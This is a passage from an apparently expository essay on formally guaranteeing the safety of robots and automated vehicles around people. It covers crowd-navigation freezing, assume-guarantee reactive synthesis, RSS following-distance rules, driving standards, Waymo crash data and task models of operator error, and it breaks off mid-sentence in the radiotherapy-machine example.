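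How much this helps depends on how dense the crowd is. If people are scattered at random with density ρ per square metre, the chance that nobody is within 1.45 metres is exp(−ρπ·1.45²). At 0.1 people per square metre this is 52 per cent, so the robot can move about half the time. At 0.55, the density at which the reactive planner stalled, it is under 3 per cent. Replanning removes the freezing caused by looking too far ahead with a fixed plan. The robot still freezes in a dense crowd because someone nearby could always step into its way, and refining the robot's own planning cannot prevent this.

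Better prediction of people's motion also helps, if the designer is willing to trust it. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) compares a planner that accounts for where people are heading with a baseline that considers only their current positions. The baseline's success rate fell from 78 per cent in sparse crowds to 18 per cent in dense ones, mostly because of collisions. The new planner had no collisions in 300 trials, but its paths were longer, averaging 18.75 metres in dense crowds compared with the baseline's 14.43. So a coarse model can also make a robot take too many risks. However, the improvement comes from ruling out sudden changes of direction, which a worst-case analysis has to allow. Some predictors reduce this problem by lowering their confidence in a model of a person when that person stops behaving as the model predicts.

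### Learned planners and people who do not yield

Many recent planners learn from simulated crowds how people and robots affect each other. It is hard to judge whether these planners avoid freezing by taking more risks when the simulated pedestrians step aside for the robot. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran each planner first with simulated pedestrians who reacted to the robot, and then with ones who followed the recorded movements of real people and ignored the robot, as people may do when a robot is small and easy to overlook.

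The table shows the results on real pedestrian data, with 500 test episodes per setting. CrowdAttn and SARL are learned planners that choose the robot's movements directly. ORCA computes a velocity that avoids collisions if everyone else does their share of the avoiding. MPC plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. HiCrowd, the new method, adds to MPC a learned component that steers the robot towards a group walking in a suitable direction, so that it moves with them. "Frozen" is the share of time steps in which the robot stood still.

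| Planner | Collisions, people react | Timeouts, people react | Frozen, people react | Collisions, people ignore robot | Timeouts, people ignore robot | Frozen, people ignore robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 12% | 0% | 0.1% |
| MPC | 0% | 2% | 1.0% | 9% | 15% | 5.6% |
| CrowdAttn | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 44% | 1% | 0.5% |
| ORCA | 0% | 23% | 1.3% | 26% | 13% | 4.4% |
| SARL | 0% | 22% | 5.1% | 71% | 5% | 1.4% |

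No planner collided with anyone when the simulated pedestrians reacted to the robot. The pedestrians used ORCA themselves, so they did much of the avoiding. When they ignored the robot, the two older learned planners froze less than MPC and ORCA but collided far more often. On these data, they do seem to avoid freezing by risking more collisions. HiCrowd managed this trade-off much better, with no timeouts and a collision rate three percentage points higher than MPC's.

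The trade-off doesn't always hold, though. In a second, synthetic crowd that also ignored the robot, SARL froze more than MPC (4.0 against 2.3 per cent of the time) and collided more (50 against 9 per cent of episodes), while HiCrowd froze and collided less than MPC.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a planner in a simulated arena of 9 square metres with 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested it with up to 21. It reached the goal in over 99 per cent of episodes and froze much less than ORCA, but only 86 per cent of episodes were free of collisions. The method reduces the penalty for coming close to people as the crowd gets denser, so that the penalty doesn't overwhelm the reward for progress. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) tests planners among pedestrians who never respond to the robot. With 30 pedestrians,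 the best planner collided in 12 per cent of runs.

Real crowds may be easier to navigate than the simulated ones. Zhu and colleagues also sent their robot across a busy science museum 20 times and saw no collisions or freezing. A supervisor walked with the robot and had to hold a handle for it to move. Even taken at face value, 20 crossings without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

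## Assumptions about people in reactive synthesis

The planners that got robots through crowds relied on people to make room, but nobody had written down exactly what people needed to do. Reactive synthesis requires the designer to write it down. Instead of checking a finished controller, a computer constructs one from a specification of the form

**A → φ**

The assumption A is a temporal formula about how people and the rest of the environment behave. The guarantee φ is the property that the system must have if A holds. A controller is correct if every run it allows either violates A or satisfies φ.

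In *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019) wrote assumptions of this kind for a robot that carries work to and from a person's desk. When someone is in the way, the robot asks them to move, and A includes the assumption that they have moved by the next time step. A also rules out people stepping into a place they can see the robot heading for, and limits how much work the person can finish in one step. Under these assumptions, the person should always have work to do, but never a stressful amount.

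For arbitrary LTL formulas, finding a controller takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Many researchers therefore use GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of LTL for which synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of game states. In GR(1), both A and φ are conjunctions of three types of formula:

- a condition on the initial state;
- G B, where B relates one moment to the next ("anyone in the way now is out of the way next");
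- G F B, where B describes something that must keep recurring ("the way is clear again and again").

A G F formula in A is a fairness assumption, which verifiers of stochastic games also use.

### Controllers that make people break the assumption

A run that violates A counts as a success even if the controller caused the violation. Suppose the car's designer wants the pedestrian to cross first, safely:

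**φ = ¬crash U pedestrian across**

The car cannot enforce this, because the pedestrian may never go. The designer therefore assumes that the pedestrian goes at some point, but never in the same second as the car:

**A = F (pedestrian goes) ∧ G ¬(both go)**

The intended controller always waits, and under A the pedestrian eventually goes and gets across safely. However, a controller that sends the car in the first second also satisfies A → φ, because it makes A false on every run. If the pedestrian waits, the car gets across, the encounter ends and the pedestrian never goes, so A is false. If the pedestrian goes too, the run ends in a crash, but A is false because both went in the same second.

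A synthesised system can meet its specification by causing its assumptions about the environment to fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured, and then injures a player. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, give the example of a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's own. It must keep the total force free of jitter, provided that the pilot's inputs are well behaved. Those inputs depend partly on the forces the pilot feels, so the stabiliser could meet its specification by provoking erratic inputs. The paper reports that synthesised systems tend to work towards violating their assumptions.

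GR(1) synthesis prevents some of this. The controller must keep its next-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its next-step assumptions, so it cannot break a guarantee now because the environment will have to break an assumption later. The 2014 paper shows the limits of this protection. Suppose a client must keep making requests but may not repeat a request before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything forces the client to break one of these assumptions. If φ requires a grant in the step after each request, the GR(1) rule excludes this controller because it breaks φ first. If φ only requires a grant eventually, the controller does not break it at any particular step, so refusing every request is still correct.

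A more general defence restricts which assumptions are allowed. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) accepts A only if the environment has a strategy that satisfies A whatever the system does. The covered behaviour H is then the set of human strategies that guarantee A, and H must not be empty. The crossing assumption above fails this test because no pedestrian can satisfy it against a car that goes at once. The designer could replace it with "if the car waits forever, the pedestrian eventually goes", which a pedestrian can always satisfy by going at once. A car that goes first now breaks φ without making A false, so only the waiting car is correct. The test can be slow, because deciding whether an LTL formula passes it is 2EXPTIME-complete.

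### Computing a sufficient assumption

If no controller can enforce φ, the designer may not know what to assume about the environment. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute an assumption from φ alone. They look for one that makes φ achievable, that the environment can satisfy, and that restricts the environment as little as possible.

There may be no single weakest assumption. Suppose a taxi must pick one of two station exits and wait there until a passenger comes. It is enough to assume that someone eventually comes to the north exit, or to assume the same of the south exit. It is not enough to assume only that someone comes to one exit or the other, because the taxi wouldn't know where to wait. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with an example that has the same structure but uses electronic signals.

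Their algorithm works on a game graph in which the system and the environment take turns:

1. Find every state from which φ can still come true if both sides cooperate. Forbid each environment move that leads out of this set.
2. If this is not enough, add fairness conditions. A fairness condition on a move means that if the state where the move is available recurs forever, the environment makes that move infinitely often. Start with conditions on all environment moves, and remove them one at a time as long as the system can still win.

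The first step takes polynomial time. The second produces a set of conditions from which none can be removed, though a different set may be smaller, and finding the smallest is NP-hard. To check whether a set of conditions is enough, the algorithm replaces the fair choices with random ones. This works because a random choice that recurs forever produces every available move infinitely often, with probability 1.

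We can apply the method to "never a crash and eventually across" by letting the car choose first in each second. The only pedestrian move that leads out of the cooperative set is to go when the car goes. Once the algorithm forbids this move, the car can get across by going immediately, so the method needs no fairness conditions and the computed assumption is that pedestrians always give way.

Assuming that the pedestrian eventually goes if the car keeps waiting would also be enough, because the car could then wait. The algorithm doesn't find this more courteous solution because it forbids dangerous moves before it considers fairness. It also can't determine which assumption is true of real pedestrians, because that requires statistical evidence. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn more generally that designers may choose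 assumptions because they make a controller possible, not because they describe the real surroundings.

### Levels of cooperation

Bloem and colleagues deal with forced violations by ranking controllers according to what they enforce and what they keep possible. A property stays possible if, from every point the controlled system can reach, at least one continuation satisfies it. Combining the two criteria gives 14 levels, and the controller enforces A → φ at six of them.

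The example is an IT provider with a customer whose computer may break. The provider must either deliver a new computer or repair the old one and leave free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic jams eventually clear and that a technician with a clear road eventually succeeds. However, the provider can itself block the road. The table starts with the strictest level.

| Enforced | Also stays possible | What the provider does |
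|---|---|---|
| A and φ | – | Not achievable, since the provider cannot clear all traffic |
| φ | A | Keeps delivering new computers and leaves the road open |
| φ | – | Keeps delivering new computers but blocks the road |
| A → φ | A and φ together | Sends a technician with supplies and leaves the road open |
| A → φ | φ | Blocks the road but delivers supplies, in case the computer recovers by itself |
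| A → φ | – | Blocks the road and does nothing else |

The order is strict, except that delivering computers while blocking the road is neither better nor worse than sending the technician, because the first favours the guarantee and the second favours the assumption.

At the remaining eight levels the controller cannot ensure A → φ, so it depends on help. Again starting with the strictest, though some of these are not comparable with each other, they are:

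- the controller enforces A, and φ stays possible;
- A and φ stay possible on the same run;
- the controller enforces A only;
- A and φ each stay possible, but perhaps not on the same run;
- φ stays possible;
- A stays possible, and so does A → φ;
- A stays possible;
- A → φ stays possible.

At the crossing, with the designer's original assumption, both the car that goes at once and the car that waits enforce A → φ. If the car goes at once, neither A nor φ can hold, but if it waits, both can still hold together because the pedestrian can still go at any time. A synthesis tool that searches for the highest achievable level will therefore choose the waiting car. Bloem and colleagues' procedure does this, and also moves to a higher level during operation if the environment's behaviour allows it. Its worst-case time is doubly exponential, like that of ordinary LTL synthesis.

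### Admissible strategies

The cooperation levels don't depend on what people want. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) takes their goals into account, but cautiously. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every strategy of the other players and better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. In assume-admissible synthesis, H is the set of admissible human strategies. The controller's strategy must be admissible and must achieve the controller's goal against every strategy in H.

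Admissibility is one of the weakest rationality assumptions in use. It requires only that people avoid a strategy when another does at least as well in every case and better in some, and they need not predict what the system will do. The players also don't have to coordinate. Brenguier and colleagues prove that all players achieve their goals if each independently picks any admissible strategy that achieves their own goal against every admissible strategy of the others.

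Rules based on equilibrium lack this property, as their example of a task scheduler and a device driver shows. The two can be in equilibrium by following one exact sequence of requests and grants, with each programmed to permanently block the other's goal after any deviation, but no engineer would want such a scheduler. Under the assume-admissible rule, the scheduler has to handle every driver that behaves sensibly given its own goal. Checking whether suitable strategies exist is PSPACE-complete for a broad class of goals, and takes polynomial time if each goal is only to visit certain states infinitely often. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the method to games with simultaneous choices, such as the crossing example.

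At the crossing, however, admissibility excludes no pedestrian strategies. The pedestrian does better by going if the car waits and by waiting if the car goes, so neither action dominates the other. The same is true in the version over time, where a pedestrian's strategy amounts to how many seconds to wait before going. For any two waiting times, each is better than the other against some car. H therefore still contains every strategy in the model, and the car must again plan for the worst case.

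Admissibility does help with moves that are bad for the pedestrian whatever the car does. When we added the option of walking into a stationary car, the car could no longer guarantee "never a crash" by waiting. If a collision lowers the pedestrian's payoff by 100, the pedestrian's option to wait dominates walking into the car. Assume-admissible synthesis therefore excludes that move, and the car can again guarantee "never a crash" by waiting.

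The result also depends on the goal that the designer attributes to people. If pedestrians care only about avoiding a crash, never stepping out dominates every other strategy. H then contains only pedestrians who never step out, and a car that goes at once is provably safe. A small error in describing people's goals can therefore reduce the covered behaviour from everything to almost nothing. The volunteers who deliberately tested Soni and Fox's safety operator did not have the goals that a designer would have written down.

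### Calling the driver in time

Another option is to keep the doubtful assumption but watch for violations, and have a person ready to take over. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, do this for partly automated cars. Their system consists of an automatic controller, a driver and an advisory controller that decides when the driver should take over. It has to meet four criteria:

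- it decides from past and present observations, not from predictions;
- it calls the driver as little as possible, according to a cost function;
- it calls at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the driver's response time;
- the automatic controller operates correctly until the call and for the next T − 1 steps.

If no controller can enforce φ, the environment has a counterstrategy, a plan that defeats every controller. Li and colleagues draw the counterstrategy as a graph and mark the states where failure is imminent or where the environment can force it. They remove all states from which failure is fewer than T steps away. In the remaining graph, they look for the set of environment moves with the lowest total weight that cuts every path from the start towards failure, a standard minimum-cut problem. A move's weight roughly measures how likely it is to lead to failure and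 how long the driver would have to stay in control. The assumption A is that none of the moves in the cut occurs, and the advisory controller calls the driver as soon as one does.

In their example, car A must follow car B on a road divided into squares, and car C can cut in between them and block A's view of B. With T = 1, the method found three moves by the other cars, all from the starting position, that should trigger a call.

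The proof depends on the driver responding within T steps. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so with one-second steps T would have to be at least 3 to cover that range. The proof also doesn't cover what the driver does after taking over, because the model lets the driver respond in any way. The method therefore replaces an assumption about other road users with one about how alert and competent the driver is, and it offers no evidence for the new one.

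### Advice that restricts people as little as possible

*Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) turns the assumption about people's behavior into advice for them. It treats people as willing to help but not controllable. To keep a pedestrian safe from a driverless car, one could advise them never to cross the street, but advising them not to cross when the car is close is much less restrictive.

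In their model, an adviser is a function that lists, for each state in which the person moves, the actions to avoid. To build a basic adviser, the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the two sides cannot prevent failure even by cooperating. It then forbids all human actions that lead into this set. For a safety property, this is essentially the first step of Chatterjee and colleagues' method.

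Tumova and Dimarogonas then measure how limiting an adviser is by the long-run average number of forbidden actions per human turn, assuming the least favourable human behaviour and the best system strategy. By this measure, the basic adviser is not always the best. In one of their examples, a person can take either a branch with no restrictions or a branch where one action is forbidden at every turn. The basic adviser has a limitation of 1, because the person may take the restricted branch. Advising against that branch at the outset adds one restriction but lowers the long-run average to zero.

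The basic adviser's restrictions are hard advice, because ignoring any of them makes failure unavoidable. Additional restrictions, such as the advice about which branch to take, are soft. If the person ignores soft advice, the system switches to another adviser that permits what the person did and still guarantees safety. If the person ignores hard advice, the system can only stop immediately. The algorithm finds the least limiting adviser by solving a separate game for each candidate, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of human actions. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how often people would follow either kind of advice.

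### What happens after the assumption fails

A specification of the form A → φ places no requirements on the controller once A is false. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When one plane too many arrives, a correct controller may stop serving all of them. Responding a little more slowly or turning one plane away would be better. The paper therefore lists three goals besides correctness: satisfy φ as far as possible even when A fails, keep trying when success depends on luck or goodwill, and help the environment satisfy A.

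Several methods address the first of these goals. Robust synthesis limits how badly φ may fail in proportion to how badly A has failed. A k-resilient controller still meets φ if at most k violations of next-step assumptions occur between periods of good behaviour, provided those periods are long enough for it to recover. With k = 1, a delivery robot must cope with a person who fails to move aside once, but not with one who fails repeatedly in quick succession.

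A system must detect a violation before it can respond to it. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers after violations. In that paper, a violation consists of the state of the robot and its surroundings at one moment and the state of the surroundings at the next, so a monitor can detect it by comparing consecutive observations. But fairness assumptions are liveness properties, so a car that relies on the pedestrian eventually going can never detect a violation, however long the pedestrian stands at the kerb.

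Georgescu and colleagues revise the specification itself after a violation. They first weaken A just enough to allow what happened. If no controller can then enforce φ, they use the environment's counterstrategies to find parts of φ to weaken. They weaken a formula by making it apply in fewer situations, making it accept more outcomes, or replacing "now" with "eventually".

Georgescu and colleagues' main example is a controller that gives two devices access to a shared connection, on the assumption that a third party never locks it. After someone did lock it, an earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the guarantee that no device gets access while the connection is locked. Georgescu and colleagues show that the controller can keep every original guarantee if it assumes only that the connection always becomes available again eventually. In their case studies, their method found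 revisions that preserved all of the guarantees.

This may be harder when the assumption concerns how quickly people act. Suppose someone doesn't move aside for Schlossman and colleagues' robot by the next time step. The designer could assume instead that people move aside eventually, but the robot might then have to wait arbitrarily long while the person at the desk runs out of work, so it could no longer guarantee a steady supply. The designer would have to weaken the guarantee or find a time limit that people do keep to. At a crossing, revising the assumption after a violation could be too late, because the first violation may be a crash.

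## Rules that fix which human behaviour is reasonably foreseeable

Designers who write their own assumptions about people can pick those that make a proof possible. On public roads, the choice also affects people who had no say in it. Engineers and regulators have therefore begun to agree on which behaviour by other road users an automated car must be ready for. Their rules leave out some things people do, but do not depend on people being rational.

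The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, points out that a car surrounded by traffic cannot rule out a crash, because another car could swerve into it. RSS therefore requires only that the car never causes a crash. It is meant to formalise the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

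### The minimum following distance

The simplest RSS rule is about not hitting the car in front. If the rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the gap between them must be at least

**d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B**

or zero if this is negative. The parameters are:

- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
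- b, the least it will brake afterwards;
- B, the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then d = 12.5 + 0.4 + 70.2 − 39.1, or about 44 metres. The result is sensitive to the parameters:

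| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 44 m |
| The rear car brakes at 8 or more, not 5 | 18 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10, not 8 | 52 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 83 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 89 m |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car uses induction over time. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that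 combine software with continuous motion.

The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses. If it brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has allowed for 8 m/s², a rear car 44 metres behind may hit it at about 32 km/h, even though the rear car followed every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. A larger B makes the assumption true more often but makes the car more defensive. With no limit on B, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove similar results for lane changes, junctions and obstructed views, and conclude that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules.

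RSS is thus an assume-guarantee specification in which the covered behaviour H contains only strategies that stay within the limits. If someone breaks those limits, RSS still requires the car to avoid a crash when it can do so without causing another.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can give too short a distance. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. If the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, while the paper's corrected version gives 2.4 metres.

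They also list ways in which reality can break the assumptions, such as upgraded brakes on the car ahead, a sudden patch of ice or a boulder that stops the front car instantly. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, they give minimum distances ranging from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. They suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow classes, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving safety within each class, so that a car need not always keep the longest distance. Each proof then applies only if the car has correctly identified the current class of conditions.

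### Pedestrians and priority

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same method with different numbers. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, the car must be able to stop at least half a metre from someone standing in the road. This distance is based on the assumption that the pedestrian accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared for half a second, then slows down at the same rate. A child who kept accelerating at that rate for two seconds would cover 4 metres.

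When the car has a green light, it may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. At 50 km/h, with the same limits as before, it needs about 31 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out beyond that distance, the car must brake and let them cross. If they step out closer and the car hits them, the car is not responsible.

In the crossing example, RSS would settle who goes first by giving one side priority. If the car has priority, H excludes pedestrians who step out too late for the car to stop, so a car that goes immediately can comply with the rules and still hit someone.

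### Three documents that define the foreseeable

IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model for a set of traffic scenarios. These are assumptions such as how hard the car in front might brake. According to the IEEE working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The 2022 edition is current, and IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, that adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. A separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose and validate numerical values for the assumptions.

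*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and must avoid any other collision that it safely can. A human benchmark helps to define what is preventable. In conditions that the text doesn't specify, the original version, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, requires a system to reduce risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. This defines H indirectly, as the behaviour that such a driver could cope with.

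Other parts of the regulation are numerical. The original version requires a gap of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, close to the 24 metres that RSS gives with the limits in the example. One condition for cut-ins is that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

The current series of amendments took effect in January 2023 and allows speeds up to 130 km/h. Governments are still revising it, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 to reword the paragraph on preventable collisions. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these too require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver.

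ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when a system's design or performance falls short even though nothing has broken. It covers both the people who use the car and those around it. ISO (2022) includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in its scope but excludes feature abuse, which it defines as deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A driver who stops watching the road because the system seems reliable is an obvious candidate for foreseeable misuse. The 2019 predecessor classes deliberately altering how the system operates as abuse. The 2022 edition is current, though ISO (2026) began work on a revised draft in July 2026.

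### Objections to the rules

Companies that sell automated cars have helped write the rules. Mobileye developed RSS. Its parent company, Intel, funded the study by Koopman and colleagues and employed one of them, Weast, who also chaired the IEEE 2846 group. IEEE (2022) lists an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber. A company that wants its cars to keep up with traffic has a reason to prefer assumptions that allow shorter gaps.

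An advantage of these rules is that anyone can compare a published assumption with traffic data, which is impossible if a manufacturer keeps its assumptions private. The IEEE group also published a review of research on how road users move. Traffic data can be used to measure how often drivers brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, but not to decide what frequency is acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves want regulators to set the values.

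A second objection is that the people most at risk are often the ones who break the rules, such as small children who don't know who has priority. Koopman and colleagues reply that if cars assumed a child was about to run out from behind every parked vehicle, traffic would be gridlocked all day, which is the freezing robot problem on a city scale. They propose that cars become more cautious when there are signs of danger, such as children nearby or a ball rolling into the street. Slowing to 20 km/h cuts the stopping distance in the example from 31 metres to about 8. This policy seems sensible, but it makes the guarantee depend on how well the car judges the situation.

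I think the most serious objection to RSS is that it assesses a car by whether it is to blame for a crash, although a pedestrian's injuries are the same whoever is at fault. A fleet could follow every rule and still hit many people who misjudged its cars. One reply is that no car can do better by its own behaviour alone. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) argues that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither possible nor meaningful. This is a good argument against demanding zero crashes, but it doesn't justify leaving the crashes that happen uncounted.

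Under RSS, the duty to avoid a crash when possible applies only once the situation is already dangerous, and the evasive manoeuvre only has to work if the other road user carries on as before. Defenders can also point to this duty, but it doesn't require the car to slow down in advance for people who might break the rules, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues didn't want cars to drive extremely slowly all the time.

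### Counting crashes instead

A safety claim can also rest on measured harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared their record with that of human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or worse, and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

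*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

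*Rise of the machines* also helps to separate blame from harm. According to its abstract, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. RSS covers only the first kind of crash, but a crash count includes both.

A crash record includes whatever people actually did, so using it doesn't require a list of foreseeable behaviour. It estimates the probability of failure under the real distribution of human strategies (μ in the first section), but only as an average over the software, roads and traffic in the sample. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that firm conclusions are difficult because Waymo's cars and software change constantly.

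Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised the same problem in 2017. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or about 30 million miles. They wanted automated cars to be a thousand times safer, and calculated that demonstrating this would take on the order of 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after every change to the planning software. Waymo's 270 million miles are enough for a useful comparison with human drivers, but are less than a hundredth of that distance.

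An average can also hide a specific weakness. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year. Corrections made after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem.

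Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its crash figures. They would probably fall outside RSS too, since its rules are mainly about keeping clear of other road users. UN Regulation 157, which does not apply in California, does cover such situations. It gives roadworks and approaching emergency or enforcement vehicles as examples of events that are very likely to happen and that require the system to hand control back to the driver, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take over.

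## Task models of operators with generated errors

Nurses who program drug pumps and technicians who run radiotherapy machines have a fixed procedure to follow, unlike the strangers that road rules have to cover. A designer can therefore start with a narrow covered behaviour H, containing only strategies that follow the procedure, and then add the errors that people make.

### Procedures as task models

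Human-factors engineers usually record a procedure as a task model, a tree that breaks a job down into smaller and smaller parts. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, made such trees usable in formal verification. Their language, the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), divides a task into activities, which have goals, and finally into single actions such as pressing a key. An activity can have three kinds of condition:

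- a precondition, which must be true before the activity starts;
- a repeat condition, which must be true for the person to do it again;
- a completion condition, which is true once the activity is finished.

A decomposition operator specifies how many parts of an activity a person does and how those parts relate in time. With *ord*, the person does all the parts in the given order. With *xor*, they do exactly one, and with *or_seq* they do one or more, one at a time. Six other operators cover cases such as when parts may overlap.

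One example is a nurse setting the minimum delay between doses on a pain-medication pump. The precondition is that the display shows the delay screen, and the completion condition is that it no longer does. The activity has two parts, joined by *ord*: changing the value, then pressing Enter. The repeat condition for the first part is that the displayed value still differs from the prescription.

A translator turns each activity and action into a small state machine with the states "ready", "executing" and "done". Engineers combine these machines with models of the device, its display and the operator's goal, and a model checker searches the combined model. When no errors are generated, H contains every way of following the procedure correctly.

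### Generating errors automatically

Analysts can add errors to such a model by hand, but they then test only the errors they think of. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a pilot working with an autonomous aircraft system and specifies the pilot's expected behaviour in formal contracts. Allowing one unexpected behaviour, the pilot not responding, violated two system-level requirements.

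To generate errors automatically, a program needs a list of the forms they can take. In 1993, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel classified errors by what an observer would see, whatever the cause. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, lists Hollnagel's nine basic types. Four concern timing: starting an action too early or too late, and finishing it too early or too late. The other five are:

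- omission: leaving out an action;
- jump forward: performing an action that belongs later;
- jump backward: performing an earlier action again;
- repetition: repeating the action just performed;
- intrusion: performing an action that is not in the plan.

Combinations of these produce more complicated errors, such as swapping two neighbouring steps.

The 2012 paper by Bolton and colleagues that discusses the pilot who can always crash the plane also introduces a method for generating the five types that don't involve timing. The analyst chooses a maximum number of errors, EMax. The translator then replaces each action in the task model with a structure that offers:

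- the correct action;
- an omission, available only if nothing else in the structure has happened;
- up to EMax repetitions of the correct action;
- up to EMax other actions, each chosen from everything the operator could do, before, after or instead of the correct one.

A counter, ECount, starts at zero and goes up by one with each error. Errors are possible only while ECount is less than EMax. The model checker searches every combination of errors within that limit and every possible device response to them.

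A person could not work through all the possible errors by hand. Suppose a device has five keys and its procedure has ten steps. An operator can make 14 different errors at each step, by skipping it, pressing the right key twice, or pressing one of the four wrong keys before, after or instead of the right one. Four such errors, each at a different step, can combine in about eight million ways.

Bolton and colleagues ran benchmarks on task models of one or two actions, with between 1 and 16 actions available to the operator. The number of states and the checking time grew roughly exponentially with EMax, and faster when more actions were available. With 16 available actions and EMax set to 8, checking one of the two-action models required more than the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

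### The radiation machine

Bolton and colleagues demonstrated the method on a model loosely based on the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray mode uses about 100 times as much beam current, and a device called a spreader must be in place to weaken the beam and spread it out. The specification was

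**G ¬(beam fires ∧ power at X-ray level ∧ spreader out of place).**

With no errors allowed, the property held. The check took 0.90 seconds and visited 1,648 states. With one error allowed, the model checker produced a counterexample after 44.11 seconds:

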